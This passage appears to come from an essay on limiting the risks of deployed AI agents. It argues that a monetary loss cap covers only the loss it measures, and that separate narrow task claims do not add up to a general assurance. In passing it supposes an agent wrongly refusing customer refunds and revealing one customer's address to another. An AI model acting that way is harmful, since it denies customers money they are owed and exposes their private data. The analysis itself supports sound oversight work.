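The cap limits only the loss it measures. If the agent wrongly refuses refunds, customers lose money and the cap doesn't apply. If the shop lets the agent write its own emails, it could reveal one customer's address to another, and a limit in euros would not prevent that. Each added tool needs its own list of losses and its own limit, and a general command line raises the same problem as the office agent.

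Narrow claims also don't add up to a broad one. If the company made separate claims for 100 tasks at 95% confidence each, and every task was just over its limit, about five would pass by luck. More importantly, staff would eventually ask for a task that none of the claims covered. The company could block it, send it to a person, or let the agent try without a claim. People buy general-purpose agents largely for that last option, so the narrow approach works best where a mistake would be serious enough to justify giving that option up.
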